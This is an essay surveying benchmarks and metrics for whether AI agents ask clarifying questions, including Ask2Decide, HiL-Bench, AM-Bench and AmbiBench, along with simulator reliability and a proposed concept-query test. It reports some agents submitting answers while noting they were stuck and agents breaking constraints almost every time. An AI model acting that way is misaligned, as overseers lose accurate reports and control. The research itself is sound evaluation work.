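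Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, of which 80 are clear and 20 have two equally likely readings. It handles every clear request correctly. On an ambiguous request, it is right half the time if it guesses and every time if it asks first. Each correct result earns 10 points and each question subtracts 2, so an assistant that already knew which reading was meant would score 1,000.

| Assistant | Questions | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right results | Regret if a mistake costs 10 | Regret if a mistake costs 90 |
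|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Never asks | 0 | none | 0% | 0 | 90 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Asks at random, one time in five | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 92 | 200 | 840 |
| Asks selectively | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 98 | 80 | 240 |

The assistant that always asks has perfect recall and results, but a low F1. If mistakes do little harm, it does no better overall than one that never asks. If they do a lot of harm, it does better than the selective assistant. F1 doesn't reflect this because it gives a missed question about deleting files the same weight as one about a font. Counting correct results ignores the burden on the overseer and gives credit for lucky guesses, which is how the assistant that never asks gets 90 right. Regret accounts for all of this, but someone has to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes and questions.

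### Ask2Decide

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much each missing fact matters. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide (November 2026), has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. The agent gets a short request and some records. An *operator*, either a person or a simulator, has a few facts that are missing from the records, such as that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The agent questions the operator, who can send at most 15 messages, and then submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so that the agent can't get every fact at once by asking "any other constraints?"

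A solver can work out the best plan for any set of facts $\theta$. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the cost of plan $x$ and $z(\theta)$ is the lowest possible cost, the plan's loss is

$$\ell(x;\theta)=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{f(x;\theta)-z(\theta)}{|z(\theta)|}\Big\}$$

An unworkable plan, such as one that brings vehicle 1 back late, has a loss of 1. The score for a hidden fact $h$ is then

$$\Delta_h(S)=\min_x\max\big\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\big\}$$

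where $S$ is the set of other hidden facts that the agent knows. This is the loss of the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether $h$ holds. Say the best route is 100 km long, or 120 km if a driver has to be back early. The short route has a loss of 1 if the driver does have to be back early, and the long one has a loss of 0.2 if not. The long route is safer, so the fact scores 0.2. If the same route is best either way, the fact scores 0 and asking about it cannot improve the plan.

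The value of a question depends on what the agent has already learned. Tang and colleagues calculate each score twice, once for an agent that knows none of the other hidden facts and once for an agent that knows them all. In one task, the score for vehicle 1's deadline falls from 0.353 to 0.007 when the agent knows the other facts, while the score for a 25-minute limit on rides rises from 0 to 0.141.

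Many of the facts that matter have a *twin*, a fact that has the same form but is about another object and doesn't affect the best plan. In the same task, one twin is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should ask about the facts that matter more often than about their twins. The benchmark has 235 hidden facts, including 95 twins.

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator calibrated on people's replies. They also gave each model every fact at the start, to see how well it could plan when it had nothing to ask.

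| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Loss with all facts given | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Loss of first plan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Unworkable first plans | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
| Relevant facts learned before first plan | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Twins learned before first plan | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |
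| Loss of final plan | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

All four models could plan reasonably well with full information, so most of the loss came from information they hadn't found. They learned the relevant facts only slightly more often than the twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions (11.2 per task) but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

The comparison with twins is a little harsh, because a twin scores 0 based on what the fact turns out to be, which the agent doesn't know before it asks. Vehicle 2 might have been due back at 9:30, which could have changed the plan, so a sensible agent could well ask about both vehicles. The unworkable plans are stronger evidence of poor asking, although each model attempted each task only once.

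Judging the models by their final plans would have hidden much of this. After feedback, three of the models ended up with almost the same loss, although their first plans had differed widely. GLM-5.3 Flash also improved a lot while asking almost nothing, because an agent can learn from a rejection that something is wrong. In ordinary use, the overseer may notice a mistake only after the agent has carried out the plan, so the first plan is a better test of whether a model asks well.

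### Coding and tool use

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 coding and database tasks that strong models could mostly solve, and removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. A request to count "quick pit stops", for instance, doesn't define "quick". The agent can use a tool to question a simulated colleague. A language model checks whether each question targets one of the gaps, and returns either the missing information or the words "irrelevant question".

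Most of the gaps appear only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written task. The main measure is F1, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, also measures recall of missing requirements and penalises redundant questions.

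In April 2026, models did poorly when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. No model solved more than 9.4% of the coding tasks when it had to ask. Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

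Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. These figures appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 there, compared with its original 24% for both kinds of task combined, so Scale may have changed how it runs the test. But 38.3 is still only about half of Claude Fable 5.2's score, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

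An overseer usually gives a model one attempt, not three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a score of 79.7 over three attempts would mean a 41% chance per attempt. This kind of score also doesn't depend on how many questions the model asks, so a model could reach it while asking far too many.

GLM-5.3 Flash almost never asked in Ask2Decide, but it scores 56.3 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, where it could hardly have solved a task without asking. This may be because a gap in HiL-Bench tends to stop the agent's work. For example, the agent can't count quick pit stops without a definition. In Ask2Decide, the records look complete, so the agent can produce a plan without noticing that anything is missing. A proxy concept is more like the Ask2Decide case, since the tank network always produces an answer.

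In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives average percentages for the complete tasks and the three versions with missing information.

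| Missing information | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain from asking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | none |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that included a question with the same agent's average result on that task with complete instructions. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions but broke the constraints almost every time. The small gain in the last row suggests that they asked questions in only about 4% of those runs.

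The score of zero is partly built into the test, because an agent can't be expected to obey a rule that has left no trace. But an agent about to open a file of credentials could still ask whether it may. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness. Over the six incomplete versions, the same models asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7% with the other three, so a developer who tests a model in one harness can't assume that it will ask as often in another.

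### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about 500,000 real sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of the times it stopped work, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

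Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Usage records can't settle this, because nobody has marked where Claude should have asked. But in 32% of interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and an earlier question might have made some of those interruptions unnecessary. A Claude model classified the reasons for Claude's stops and people's interruptions, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

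### How well simulators stand in for people

User simulators supplied the answers in most of these tests, as they did in much of the training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with some.

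The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving more information at the start and being more polite and cooperative than people. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. This is a serious problem for testing whether a model asks well, because a model that never asks will look fine if the user volunteers everything. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated users.

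The automatic scoring was also unreliable. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures to be successful.

Simulated users can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 18 shopping tasks of varying difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent failed every time with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On one group of moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks may be due to selection, because the researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, and some tasks will have met that criterion by bad luck. The agent also succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard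 American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that testing with a single simulated user would hide.

For Ask2Decide, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulator. With people, 32.9% of first plans and 7.6% of final plans were unworkable, compared with 48.5% and 6.1% with the ordinary simulator. The ordinary simulator therefore made the agent's first plans look worse and its recovery look slightly better. The simulator that Tang and colleagues calibrated on these sessions left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. Missing facts led to many more unworkable first plans with both simulators, so their main finding didn't depend on the choice of simulator.

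Simulators are themselves difficult to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work, dropping constraints or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six of the ten, and none caught the favouritism. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they had designed both the checks and the faults.

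In tests of concept queries, a simulated overseer is also given the exact concept it should want and may easily understand a description written by a similar model, while a real overseer may misread the description or may not have decided which concept they want. The 451-person study recommends comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds, and tests of concept queries should do the same.

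### A test for concept queries

Like most of the training, these benchmarks concern facts or rules missing from the current task, not ambiguity in the examples a model learned from. AmbiBench, an early benchmark from *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to concept queries. Each sentence in it has two features, either of which could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The learner has to work out which feature matters from instructions or up to 20 labelled examples. The best model was more accurate than people at learning from examples, but both did worse than an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples show which feature matters and is always right after that.

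The models in AmbiBench could only guess because they had no way to ask. A test for concept queries could keep AmbiBench's paired features and let the model ask an overseer a question.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to sort customers' messages into a fast and a slow queue. In training, every message in the fast queue reports an outage and comes from a business, and every message in the slow queue is a billing query from a private customer. "Outage" and "business customer" fit the data equally well, and a coin toss decides which one the overseer means. The developer should first check that people also find the pair ambiguous. In one AmbiBench task, which depended on whether a sentence contained a negation, people answered correctly every time without being told what to look for. A model with the same strong default would have little reason to ask.

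The tester next finds out which concept the model learned by running a copy of it, without feedback, on outages reported by private customers and billing queries from businesses. If the copy sends nearly all the business queries to the fast queue and nearly all the private outages to the slow one, it has learned "business customer". Without this step, a model that happened to learn the intended concept would look as if it had asked well or hadn't needed to ask. Researchers did something similar in CoinRun by moving the coin.

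The original model then sorts a stream of ordinary messages. The first message that separates the concepts arrives at a random point. The tester records whether the model asks before that message arrives, after it arrives but before sorting it, after sorting it, or never. Asking at either of the first two points prevents the mistake. The advantage of waiting for the message is that the model interrupts no one if no such message comes. The CoinRun experiments also recorded when the agent asked.

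The question must also name the real alternatives, because a vague one such as "How should I handle unusual messages?" might get a useful reply by luck. To check this, the tester could show a judge the question and a list of five possible pairs of concepts, without revealing which pair is in the data, and count the question only if the judge picks the right pair. The judge in HiL-Bench similarly matches questions to known gaps. If the model also describes its current behaviour, the tester can compare that description with how the copy behaves.

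After the overseer answers, the model sorts new messages of both separating kinds, with different wording and subjects. If it correctly sorts only those that resemble the message it asked about, it has memorised an exception. Because of the coin toss, about half the answers will contradict what the model had learned, and those runs show whether it can change its concept. HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide test whether an agent uses an answer within the same task. The test should also include a few cases to which the answer doesn't apply, like those in the C3PO experiments.

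The test needs two controls. In the first, as in training a model to ask, some labelled messages separate the concepts, so the model doesn't need to ask about them. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used clear requests in this way, and every AM-Bench task has a complete version. In the second, the concepts remain ambiguous but no later message separates them, so the answer would change nothing. This is the same idea as the twins in Ask2Decide.

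A random baseline asks as often as the model does, but at random times and about randomly chosen features. This baseline matters because random requests beat all the uncertainty triggers in CoinRun. For the upper bound, the tester tells a model about both concepts without saying which one the overseer means, so it can ask the right question immediately.

For example, let 20 of 100 new messages separate the concepts, and let a question cost as much as two mistakes. A model that never asks has the right concept in half the runs, so it averages 90 correct messages. The upper bound scores $100-2=98$. Suppose the model being tested asks the right question in 60% of runs and a useless one in another 10%. It scores

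$$90+0.6\times10-0.7\times2=94.6$$

If the random baseline asks in 70% of runs and hits on the right pair one time in ten, it scores 89.3. The model has therefore covered

$$\frac{94.6-89.3}{98-89.3}\approx 61\%$$

of the distance from random asking to the upper bound. The tester should report needless questions in the two controls separately, because an average could hide them.

The test needs more than one pair of concepts, since a model might happen to know that outages are urgent. Even 40 unrelated pairs would not be enough to distinguish two models of similar ability, because if a model asked the right question in 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 45% to 75%.

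Each of these studies covers some of the steps, but none covers the whole sequence. AmbiBench puts the ambiguity in the prompt, and its models can't ask. CoinRun puts it in the agent's weights, but the agent can't ask in words. HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide let the agent ask in words, but only about facts and rules missing from the task. The main remaining experiment is to fine-tune a language model on examples that fit two concepts and see whether it asks which one its overseer meant.
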